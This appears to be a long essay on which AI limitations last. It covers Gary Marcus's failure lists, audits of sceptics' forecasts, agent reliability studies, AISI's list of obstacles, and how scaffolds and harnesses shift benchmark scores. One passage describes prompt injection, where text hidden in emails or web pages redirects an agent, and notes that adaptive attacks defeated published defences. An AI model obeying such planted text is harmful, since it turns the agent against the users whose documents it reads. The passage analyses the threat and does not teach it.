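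The closest tests of 2026 models use prompts that resemble Marcus's. Will Keleher asks every new image generator for the silhouette of a spider with its left front leg missing. Keleher's *Nano Banana 2 Partially Passes the Seven-legged Spider Test* reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 still drew eight legs, though it had stopped adding extra ones, a common error a year earlier. His *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want* reports that ChatGPT Images 2.0 did better by removing a leg, but it removed the wrong one, and his attempts to correct it produced a spider with five legs. Popularity is a poor guide to how well a model follows such prompts. In December 2025, the blogger minimaxir's *Nano Banana Pro* noted that OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5 ranked above Nano Banana Pro on a public leaderboard but had more trouble with a complex prompt that included neatly formatted computer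 code.

Marcus blamed such failures on the nature of LLMs and predicted that people would still find them easily at the end of 2027. The spider tests support his prediction so far, but they consist of one man trying one prompt. It had taken Marcus less than an hour to find half a dozen failures that a teenager could spot, so anyone can test his prediction by repeating that exercise in December 2027.

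### The GPT-2 list and its successors

Marcus had been collecting failures of this kind in text models since before the bet. In January 2020, The Gradient published his *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, a set of easy questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 got wrong. GPT-2 could not reliably add small numbers, and it could not infer that Peter loves Susan from the facts that Peter lives in Springfield and everyone in Springfield loves Susan. Marcus took the failures as a clear sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

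OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. That August, Marcus and Davis (2020) criticized it in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, using a new set of problems. In *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025), Benjamin Todd traced how later models did on the questions that earlier ones had failed. GPT-3 could answer most of the questions that GPT-2 had failed, and GPT-4 could answer most of the 15 that GPT-3 had failed.

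The way Marcus and Davis built the second list makes progress look somewhat larger than it was. They explained that they had designed the questions to be hard for current systems, and had dropped any that a game running on a version of GPT-3 answered reasonably, without recording how many they dropped. When a test is built from one model's failures, the next model is likely to score higher whether or not it is better overall. GPT-4's improvement is too large and too general for this effect to explain all of it, but the effect would make even a small improvement look as if a limitation had been overcome.

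In February 2025 Marcus asked ChatGPT for a table of US states with their population, area and median income, and cited its mistakes as evidence against the idea that human-level AI was close. He had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Todd put the same questions to o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI sold for $20 a month, and got all 50 states without the mistakes Marcus had reported. Marcus had tested a model well behind the best one available and drawn a conclusion about AI in general, an error that Gringras and Salahshoor found throughout the academic literature.

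Todd also agreed with Marcus that agents (models that carry out tasks by using tools in a loop) did not yet work well. That was a fair description of early 2025, but it soon became outdated. In April 2026 Anand, who keeps a public list of things LLMs cannot do, crossed out the claim that agents could work independently for about six minutes, and noted that they now ran for several hours.

Marcus doesn't think these reversals refute him. He granted early on, in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, that a newer model is more likely to get any given example right, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. In the comments on Alexander's 2025 post, he restated his main claim from 2022, that scaling up training data alone would not solve hallucination (confident false statements) or poor reasoning. He has a point, since the reasoning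 models that fixed his table had a good deal of extra training by trial and error. But his claim about scaling is much narrower than "LLMs can't do this", which is what many readers of his lists would have taken away.

### Marcus's record as a whole

Marcus's few famous lists are a small part of what he has written. For *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, the GitHub user davegoldblatt had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT separately extract every testable claim from the 474 posts that Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022, 2,218 claims in all. The models also graded the claims against the evidence as of March 2, 2026, and a further step reconciled their results. Among the claims that the evidence could settle, Marcus came out right more often than wrong, and he did best when he was specific and technical.

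The marcus-claims-dataset repository is public and carries a warning that no human verified its verdicts. Its creator answered critics in a Hacker News discussion, which a site called frontpage copied. He said the dataset marked 57% of 120 claims about hallucination as supported and 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble as contradicted. The evidence went most strongly against the claims that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and Marcus made more of them as the contradictions accumulated. When a reader asked why the dataset marked a claim about Tesla as supported, the creator conceded that it held no evidence trail for individual claims. He called it closer to a first draft than a final verdict, and had no good answer to the objection that an LLM was judging claims about LLMs.

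A more basic problem is that the count includes claims nobody disputes. One reader listed claims that the models had marked as supported, among them "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." A writer can raise his accuracy score by adding such statements. The total also mixes reports about existing systems with forecasts about the field, and accuracy about existing systems gives little reason to trust the forecasts. Marcus seems to have been mostly right that LLMs make things up and have security holes, but much less right that progress would stall.

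### An audit of Ed Zitron

In 2026, Dan Luu, a programmer who has checked the records of several forecasters, did a smaller audit by hand of predictions by Ed Zitron, whom he calls the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* concludes that Zitron was wrong on nearly every prediction that had come due, and that his reasoning was wrong too.

Some of the failed claims concern business. In November 2024 Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company", but its revenue rose by 22% in 2025 to $201 billion. He called Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot so unrealistic that the chief executive deserved to lose his job over it. Gemini reached 750 million. Other failed claims concern what AI can do. Zitron argued in 2024 that hallucinations would not get any rarer, which would keep AI at its 2024 level. In December 2024 he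 wrote that the products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier. In effect, he repeatedly forecast that AI would stay the same while its measured performance kept rising.

Luu says that he has never leaned strongly for or against AI progress, that he owns AI companies only through index funds and some early-stage investments, and that he once failed a phone interview at an AI lab. His earlier review of futurists, many of whom had promised rapid progress, found that they were generally wrong too. He sums up his position as a belief that people who call something impossible while it is happening are probably wrong. But the piece is openly contemptuous of Zitron, and having few financial conflicts doesn't prevent that kind of bias.

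Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without asking for good or bad ones, read or skimmed the posts it linked to, and removed some predictions he thought ChatGPT had misread. He did the work on four hours' sleep and expects the piece to contain errors. He has already corrected one, having taken a prediction to be about GPT-5 when it was probably about GPT-4.5.

Luu also excluded predictions that were untestable or nearly certain to come true. Someone on Reddit had scored Zitron as wrong for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, but Luu found that Zitron had predicted either a collapse or a large new round of fundraising. OpenAI raised the money, so the prediction was correct, but Luu left it out because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other. The Marcus dataset did not exclude obvious predictions. Part of the difference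 between Marcus's good score and Zitron's bad one may therefore come from the scoring rules, although Zitron's boldest predictions would have failed under any rules.

### The argument from past failures

Alexander first set out his general argument in *My Bet* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), where he described a cycle. Someone releases an impressive model. A critic, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at something trivial and concludes that the task requires true intelligence. A bigger model of the same kind then does the task, and the critic finds a slightly harder one. By 2025 he was making a stronger claim, that every time people had said AI could never do something without real understanding, AI had done it with better pattern-matching. If that continues, AI will also overcome the limitations that critics name today.

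This is a good argument against inferring, from current models' failure at a task, that the task needs a different kind of system. Vitor made that inference, and others have made it about arithmetic, simple logic and planning. It has failed often enough that a new example of a model blundering should carry little weight as evidence about what its successors will do. The psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out a limit of this argument in a debate with Alexander, *Will future deep learning models with more parameters…*. He argued that even if each new model avoided the last one's blunders, that would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence.

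The argument is weaker as a forecast, partly because people are more likely to write about limitations that AI has overcome than about those that remain. Suppose critics name 100 limitations, of which 60 are overcome. If writers later mention half of those 60 and only 5% of the other 40, the public will hear about 30 that were overcome and 2 that remain. The apparent rate is 94%, when the true one is 60%. Critics also publish the prompts that fail and forget the ones that work, so they can quickly make any imperfect system look hopeless.

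Writing down a list of limitations first and then reporting on all of them gives a better idea of the odds that a limitation will be overcome than collecting memorable reversals does. Alexander and Vitor did this with their five prompts. Anand also kept a list of five weaknesses, and by April 2026 had crossed out two, one about agents and one about drawing sketch notes. The entries on slides and on following a style guide for charts were still there, and Anand had added one about niche dialects. Neither list is a random sample of what AI cannot do. Some of the limitations that critics have named have lasted for many years.

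Vague predictions are hard to refute, whichever side makes them. Luu noticed that Zitron attached fewer dates to his predictions after several had failed, and "this will fall eventually" is just as hard to refute. The bet was informative because it had a deadline, a pass mark and a judge. Even so, Alexander gave the Imagen pictures a 3, while Surge AI's raters gave the same pictures a 1.

People also disagree about what counts as the same limitation. Alexander looks at whether a model can now do the task the critic named, while Marcus looks at whether it has the general ability the task was meant to illustrate. Marcus's 2014 challenge asked for a program that could watch any television programme or YouTube video and answer questions about it. In 2025 he said it had obviously not been solved, while readers pointed out that YouTube now had a Gemini button for asking questions about a video.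 Nobody in that exchange had figures for how accurate the answers were.

If a limitation means failure on a particular prompt, a developer can remove it by training on that prompt. If it means the underlying cause of the failures, no test result can show that it has gone, because a critic can always find another failure and attribute it to the same cause. A fair test lies between these extremes, with new prompts of a kind agreed in advance, enough of them to measure a success rate, and a human score for comparison. Winoground had most of this in 2022. The human score matters because people make mistakes too. Alexander found that GPT-4o made a mistake on a prompt involving a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline, a raven and a key, and he compared the model to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. He admits that he can't prove the comparison is right.

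In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing listed things that people said a machine would never do, such as learn from experience, use words properly or enjoy strawberries and cream. He remarked that people seldom gave any support for these claims, and he thought they reached them by induction. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all built for narrow purposes, and concludes that machines must be narrow. Turing traced many of the supposed limits to the small storage capacity of the machines people knew.

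Turing also warned that induction needs a wide sample, because otherwise we might decide, as most English children do, that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The warning applies to Alexander's argument. A critic can demonstrate most of the limitations in his cycle with a single prompt in a few minutes. That AI systems keep overcoming these limitations is much better evidence of how they will handle the next short prompt than of how they will handle work that takes a person several weeks.

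## Which limitations have lasted, and can they be told apart in advance?

A single prompt can show that a model draws a spider incorrectly. Other limitations take many runs, or a long stretch of work, to demonstrate. AI systems succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next, they state falsehoods with confidence, text hidden in their input can redirect them, and they do not learn on the job. The first two were already familiar when the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the best systems "not perfectly reliable" and listed hallucination among their limitations. Newer measurements suggest that parts of these problems have changed a good deal and other parts hardly at all.

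### Repeated runs

Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of their attempts at 100 tasks. Agent A solves the same 60 tasks every time. Agent B has a 60% chance on every task at every attempt. Over five attempts at each task, B will solve about 99 tasks at least once but only about 8 every time. An employer can give A its 60 tasks and a person the other 40, but can't divide the work with B that way. Most benchmarks report only the average, which is the same for both.

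Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) built a set of measures for differences like this one in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The Princeton group includes Arvind Narayanan, who debated Ajeya Cotra about the speed of AI progress. It tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA requires web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and the group used the 165 questions in its validation set. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the group used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

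Each agent tried every task five times. The group also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data that tools returned, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was that it had succeeded.

| Measure | What a good score requires | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | The same result each time the agent repeats a task | Little, and low in every model |
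| Fault and format robustness | Accuracy that holds up when tools fail or data formats change | Most models already near the maximum |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy that holds up when someone rewords the request | Modest gains, with large differences between models |
| Calibration | Stated confidence that matches the actual success rate | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination | Higher confidence on successes than on failures | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
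| Compliance | No broken rules, such as wrong refunds | Clear improvement on τ-bench |

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the 24 months. The combined reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?* puts the yearly gains on GAIA at about 0.21 for accuracy and 0.03 for reliability, both on scales from 0 to 1. These figures warrant caution because causaLens sells tools for making agents reliable and took the figures from the February 2026 preprint, which the group later corrected.

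The correction concerned outcome consistency. The preprint scored each task, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, as

$$1-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)},$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the $K$ runs that succeeded and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the sample variance of the results. When every result is a pass or a fail, $\hat\sigma^2$ always equals $\frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p(1-\hat p)$, so the fraction is the same for any mixture of passes and fails. With five runs, a task that the agent solved four times scored −0.25, and so did a task it solved once. As written, the formula could only separate unanimous results from mixed ones. Readers pointed out a mistake in the calculation as the preprint stated it, probably this one. The range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, their blog post about the preprint, reported therefore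 needs rechecking before anyone relies on it.

The slow trend also understates what users have gained. Robustness to faults was near its maximum from the start, so it could add little to the average. More importantly, the group designed its measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them. That makes sense for studying reliability separately, but users benefit from accuracy too. If agent B's chance on each task rose from 60% to 95%, its chance of succeeding five times in a row would rise from 8% to 77%, even if its remaining failures were just as unpredictable as before.

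Rabanser and colleagues concede that reliability might not matter if accuracy became high enough. They think an agent working unsupervised where mistakes have serious consequences would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that LLM agents are on course for that. They reject a straight-line projection of their results, which would reach perfect reliability in three years, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last. Going from 99% to 99.9% would then take as much work as going from 90% to 99%. The three-year figure is hard to reconcile with a gain of 0.03 a year on GAIA, which would add only 0.09 in that time, though it may depend on the faster gains on τ-bench. The data show that reliability has lagged accuracy, but they are much weaker evidence of when it will catch up.

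### Confidence, hidden instructions and learning on the job

Calibration and discrimination are relevant to confident false statements, although neither measures how many false statements a model makes. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the 30% that went wrong because it doesn't discriminate between successes and failures. Newer models have improved mostly in calibration. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, was even consistently underconfident, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs inevitably overrate themselves. On τ-bench, though, all the agents were severely overconfident, with modest improvement only in the newer Claude models.

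Ed Zitron's forecast that hallucinations would get no rarer was therefore too simple, even where his complaint still applies. Training can evidently change how confident a model is on average, but it has done less to help a model identify which of its answers are wrong, and that matters more to someone about to act on one of them. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a customer after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled.

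Hidden instructions raise a different problem, because somebody is trying to cause the failure. An agent that reads emails or web pages may encounter text written to redirect it, an attack called prompt injection. Rabanser and colleagues tested only ordinary variation and accidental faults, so their robustness scores don't measure resistance to such attacks. They cite a 2025 paper in which Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and others got past defences against prompt injection by using stronger attacks adapted to the defence in place. Carlini's involvement is notable because he is generally sceptical of claims that LLMs have permanent limits.

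Average scores are a poor guide to progress against an attacker. If an attack works once in a hundred independent tries, then someone who can try 200 times will succeed at least once with probability

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87.$$

A limitation can last long after a model's average score looks good. A model that has cut its failure rate from 10% to 1% has made real progress by the usual measure, but may still be unsafe to use unsupervised on a stranger's documents.

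Of the four limitations, learning on the job has been measured the least. A language model's weights, the numbers inside it, normally stay fixed after release, so a correction that a user makes on Monday helps on Tuesday only if some record of it goes back into the model's input. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2025, suggests that developers could get around this by enlarging or better using the amount of text a model can take in at once, or by finding fast methods of adjusting the weights to a particular job. Some of the experts AISI interviewed thought that human-level AI would be impossible without continual learning, meaning that a model keeps improving from experience after release. AISI suggests two benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, but gives no trend for either. Both test how well a model uses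 the text in its input, which is narrower than getting better at a job through practice.

### The AI Security Institute's list

*Understanding AI Trajectories*, a report by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, examines what still prevented AI from automating most cognitive work as of September 2025. It draws on published research, interviews with experts inside and outside AISI, and an internal workshop, and it sets out eight indicators of progress. AISI's blog post summarising the report describes six limitations and, for each, the evidence that would show progress.

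| Limitation | Evidence that would show progress |
|---|---|
| Work whose quality is hard to check | Wins, judged by people, in contests such as essay prizes |
| Work that takes a person a long time | Longer time horizons, including outside software |
| Messy, realistic settings | Better results in field tests, such as running a small business |
| Reliability | Scores on long chains of reasoning and on hallucination tests |
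| Adaptability | Better use of context, and models that adapt their own weights outside the laboratory |
| Original insight | More AI hypotheses that hold up, and AI-written papers in leading journals |

Most of the interviewees believed that scaling LLMs with more computing power and data would be enough to reach human-level AI. AISI deliberately chose them to study near-term obstacles, and warns that the report does not represent the full range of expert opinion. The list is a useful minimum, because even people who expect the current approach to succeed accepted these obstacles. It is weak evidence that there are no others, since a researcher who thinks LLMs are the wrong kind of system might have named obstacles that these experts don't recognise.

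The entry on long tasks went out of date fastest. In October 2025 AISI wrote that people still had an advantage on tasks longer than a few hours. It projected that AI would complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate by 2030, based on the length of tasks AI can complete doubling about every seven months. METR, whose research AISI was using, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at a horizon of at least 16 hours, about as long as METR's tasks can measure. That exceeds AISI's "few hours", but the results come mostly from software tasks and mean success half the time, so they don't show that an agent can be trusted with a two-day job.

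The lack of original insight has also partly eased. AISI's experts mostly agreed that AI had failed to produce new ideas of scientific value, but Michael Dickens wrote in 2026 that it was settling old mathematical conjectures. Mathematical answers are comparatively easy to check, and AISI had already noted that models do best in such fields because developers can turn a reliable check into a training signal. Progress on conjectures is therefore weaker evidence about research whose value takes years to become clear. AISI's main example of how AI performs in realistic settings was a shop that Anthropic let Claude run, which did not turn a profit. That was one test of one company's model, and it will go out of date like any other test of a particular model.

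### Two grounds for calling a limitation durable

People who call a limitation durable usually argue either from its record or from its cause. The argument from the record is that the failure has turned up in model after model. How much this should count depends on what else one assumes. Suppose that a limitation has the same unknown chance of surviving each new generation of models, and that before seeing any evidence we treat every value of that chance as equally likely. After it has survived $n$ generations, the probability that it survives the next is

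$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

On these assumptions, a limitation that has survived five generations has a 6/7 probability (about 86%) of surviving the next one, but only a 6/11 probability (about 55%) of surviving another five. A long record therefore supports a forecast for the next model much better than one for the next decade.

The assumption that the chance stays the same is also often wrong. For example, LLMs improved little at planning before GPT-5 and then very quickly. Someone who recorded only whether LLMs were worse than conventional planners would have kept recording the same limitation until it was nearly gone. Scores are more informative because they show whether a failure is shrinking. By that standard, there is more reason to expect poor consistency on GAIA to last than overconfidence.

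The argument from causes holds that some feature of the system produces the failure and that more computing power, data or training would leave the feature in place. Marcus's argument about generalisation is the best-known example. A language model learns from examples, so it does well on cases that resemble them. The world keeps producing cases that don't. More training moves the boundary of the familiar outward but leaves a boundary, and failures will keep appearing on the far side of it. This explains why a model can draw five elaborate scenes and then fail at a dog with five legs. It also fits Melanie Mitchell's observation that systems with gold medals in mathematics stumble when someone rewords a question, and the effect of rewording on several models in the Princeton tests. (Some of those rewordings were not neutral. One version of a question about the capital of the country with the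 Eiffel Tower simply asked for the population of Paris.)

The reply is that people have offered causes before and been wrong. Neither Vitor's claim about image models nor Kambhampati and colleagues' point about the fixed time per token predicted what later models could do. GPT-4 failed at planning problems when the names were disguised, but the same change barely lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. Marcus can answer that these disguised Blocksworld problems are now familiar too. But if every task a model has just managed counts as familiar, the argument no longer predicts which failures will last.

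These arguments each treated a real property of one component as a limit on the whole system. Their failure does not show that all causal arguments are bad. The interim safety report of 2024 avoided this mistake by saying that the architecture behind LLMs has, in principle, fundamental limitations in combining arbitrary steps of reasoning, but that their practical importance was unclear. Models that write out long intermediate steps have since shown that this caution was justified. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise left open whether scaling, refining and combining existing approaches would remove the limitations of current systems.

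Newer causal claims need the same scrutiny. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a paper on how software engineers gain confidence in what they build, calls three limitations of AI inherent. It says that much practical knowledge is unwritten and so missing from the training data. It also says that going straight from an English description to running code skips the work of connecting conditions in the world to what a program can detect and control, and that machine learning rests on statistics, which does not permit rigorous reasoning. Its example of unwritten knowledge is a cyclist in Finland who took a day and a half to learn that only staffed petrol stations sold fuel for a camping stove. This limitation might not last, since that fact is now written down, and an agent able to telephone shops could have found it out without any training data. Skipping the design work is a habit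 of some users, and a team could stop doing it.

The statistical objection is the most general of the three. It rules out treating a model's answer as a proof, but it still allows a separate program to check the answer, as Kambhampati and colleagues proposed for plans.

A causal argument about a limitation is most useful when it includes the conditions under which the limitation would last. Models don't learn from their users because developers freeze the weights at release, so this limitation will last roughly as long as developers do that and find no adequate substitute. Readers can watch for either of those conditions to change, which they can't do with a claim like "LLMs lack understanding."

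### Sorting failures before the results come in

Anyone deciding what to do about a failure can sort it by its remedy. A newer model may fix it, as o1 fixed the mistakes Marcus found in GPT-4o's table of American states. People may be able to manage it with checks, approvals or a narrower job for the AI. Or it may be structural, so that neither a better model of the same kind nor a better process removes it.

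Whether an unreliable system is useful often depends on the workflow. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish tools that assist a person from tools that act alone. A programmer reads a coding assistant's suggestion before using it, which helps explain why these assistants spread despite their errors. When an agent issues refunds on its own, no one checks its decisions first. A system that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may therefore be a good assistant but unacceptable as a replacement for a person.

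This kind of management is expensive when a model's confidence doesn't separate its likely failures from its successes. If it did, a company could let the agent handle the half of cases it was most confident about and send the rest to staff. On τ-bench, accepting only the more confident answers was no better than picking at random for most models, and modestly better only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. A company using the other models would have to check everything, which may cost as much as doing the work. The same model's reliability could therefore count as manageable in one office and close to structural in another. Instructions hidden in text the agent reads pose a similar problem. Developers can limit what an agent may do after it reads a stranger's text, which helps even if the model remains easy to fool, but also removes some of the reasons for using an agent.

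The categories apply to a failure in a particular use at a particular date, and failures are easy to sort correctly after the fact. A useful test would be to sort a list of failures in advance, leave the list unchanged for a year, and then report on every item. The results would also need a baseline. If newer models fixed 14 of 20 failures, someone who had predicted that all 20 would be fixed would be right about 14, and a careful sorter would have to beat that.

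Nobody seems to have published this test in full, though several people have done parts of it. Alexander and Vitor wrote down their prompts beforehand, but they made only one forecast, about one limitation. Anand lists weaknesses and records what has changed, but does not sort them by what would fix them. AISI comes closer with a dated list that includes the evidence that would count as progress, but it does not predict which limitations will be overcome first.

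The Princeton group has done the most thorough measurement. It fixed its measures before running any experiments, so that its expectation of slow progress could not influence the choice. In February 2026 it reported that reliability had improved only slightly, and it expected reliability to remain a barrier unless developers worked on it directly. The later version of the study includes GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all released after the preprint, and the improvement was still small. This checks the finding on new models, but the same group ran the check, it covers only three months, and each benchmark had a single scaffold.

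## How much do tools and scaffolding change what a model can do?

The Princeton reliability scores, like most published scores, come from models running in one scaffold. A different scaffold might have changed them a great deal or hardly at all. In September 2026, one model scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another on the same benchmark, while other researchers have swapped scaffolds and found no measurable difference. A reader has to know what the scaffold does to tell whether a failure comes from the model or the scaffold.

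### What a scaffold adds

A language model by itself turns input into text. It cannot run a program, open a file or look back at last week's work unless other software does so and puts the results into its input. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared scaffolds across several agent benchmarks, count search tools, file editors, written guides to particular kinds of task, and rules for when one model may call another as scaffolding, among other things. Four of these additions show most clearly how a model can start succeeding at a task it used to fail, with no change to its weights.

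Tool calls let a model delegate work it does badly. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. A model that makes mistakes when it multiplies two nine-digit numbers digit by digit can still get the right answer by writing a line of Python for the computer to run, though it must still produce the right request.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so the way a scaffold handles memory matters on long tasks. The scaffold can drop the oldest messages, or it can have the model summarise them and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. An agent that worked out the rules of a game in its first 20 moves may have to work them out again at move 200 if the scaffold has dropped the messages in which it did so.

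A test-and-retry loop shows the model the results of its own work. For example, a coding agent writes a function, the scaffold runs tests and returns the error messages, and the agent revises the function. A model that rarely writes a long program correctly the first time may still end up with a working one, because fixing a mistake after reading an error message is easier than never making one. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The agent wrote a runnable model of the game, simplified it on a schedule, and verified it by exact replay.

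The fourth addition is to make several attempts and select one. If a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, ten independent attempts will include at least one right answer about 89% of the time. A reliable checker, such as a full set of software tests, can identify that answer, which raises the success rate from 20% to about 89%. Without a checker, picking an attempt at random leaves the rate at 20%. Taking the most common answer helps when the wrong answers differ from one another, but it fails when most attempts contain the same mistake.

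### Twenty-nine attempts and a judge

ARC-AGI-2 is a good test of selecting among candidate answers because its puzzles come with no way to check an answer. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Several rules may fit the examples but give different answers. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, the independent researcher Johan Land (2026) generated up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle, some from a text version of the grids, some from a picture, and some from programs that the models wrote. Three runs of a judge model then read all the candidates and the reasoning behind them, and chose the two answers that the benchmark allows.

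Land's system scored 72.9% on puzzles that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, keeps unpublished. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best commercial model on the leaderboard when ARC Prize announced the result, had 54.2%. The models could not test and revise their programs on these puzzles because ARC Prize used a privacy setting that disabled tool calls, so the gain came from varied attempts and good selection. The system also combined several models, so the gain was not quite the result of better software around a single one. GPT-5.2 produced 21 of the 29 candidates and did all the judging, Gemini 3 produced seven and Claude Opus 4.5 one. The system cost $38.99 a puzzle, about twenty times as much as GPT-5.2 alone at its highest setting, which scored 52.9%.

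In Land's analysis of his own run on the public puzzles, the candidates included a correct answer for 144 of 167 test grids, and the system solved 128. The judge chose the right answer for seven grids that a majority vote would have missed. On one of them, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer, eight agreed on another wrong answer, and only one was right. The form of the input also mattered. On one puzzle, seven of the ten attempts from pictures succeeded and none of the 11 attempts by program did, while only programs solved another puzzle. A tester who had tried only text would have recorded near-total failure on both.

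More scaffolding didn't always help. Land found that prescribed reasoning templates and repeated refinement made the candidates more alike and lowered the score. Retry loops work well when the feedback is reliable, such as whether a program runs. But when several rules fit the examples, feedback from those examples can't identify the right one.

### One model, two harnesses

The clearest recent evidence about memory comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent explores games to work out their rules and goals. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with a human baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored only 7.8% on the unpublished games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders traced its low scores to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the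 model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again from a record of moves and brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. They estimated from game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. On one game where no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved anything past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol now solved all six. OpenAI had an interest in this result and ran the test itself on public games. But it already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so they were not tricks for this benchmark.

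ARC Prize then ran both kinds of harness itself on OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, using the unpublished games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
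| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted 62.7% and 99.9% are the best scores in each column, and the higher-scoring run cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. On the games that both harnesses solved, Astra finished about 3.7 times faster in the Provider Adapter and used about half as many tokens. The most surprising result is in the last row, where the score rose by more than 60 points with reasoning turned off, even though there should be little hidden reasoning to keep. Compaction or some other difference between the harnesses probably explains much of that gain, but ARC Prize reports only the combined effect of the features.

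Comparing scores misrepresents a model's progress when the harness has changed too. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, a large gain of 55 points even without the 37 that the Provider Adapter added. The credit would be split differently between model and harness if the harness were changed first, because GPT-5.6 Sol also gained from better memory.

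ARC Prize will report both harnesses from now on. It defends the Standard harness because it gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and argues that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should solve the games under those conditions. Bigio and Sanders want tests to use the settings that customers use. OpenAI's position is better for judging whether an AI system can solve these games now, because human testers could remember their reasoning between moves and a Codex user wouldn't choose a version that couldn't. The Standard score is more useful for comparing companies, or for learning how much a model depends on the software around it.

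A tester who enters one model name may be testing two models. Iacono uses the term "system distance" for changes in the tools, memory, routing and other software around a model, and gives Claude Fable 5 as an example. Anthropic reported that it could route Fable 5 requests that triggered safeguards to a different model, Opus 4.8.

### Swaps that changed little

METR measures its published time horizons mostly with two general scaffolds. In ReAct, an agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Neither scaffold has had the commercial effort that went into Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, so critics suspected that METR was underestimating the models. METR (2026) tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on its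 own tasks.

Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. METR resampled its results many times (bootstrapping) to see how easily chance could reverse a difference. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The tester worried that the products might need to process more text, but quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed the result. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max hadn't found major improvements either.

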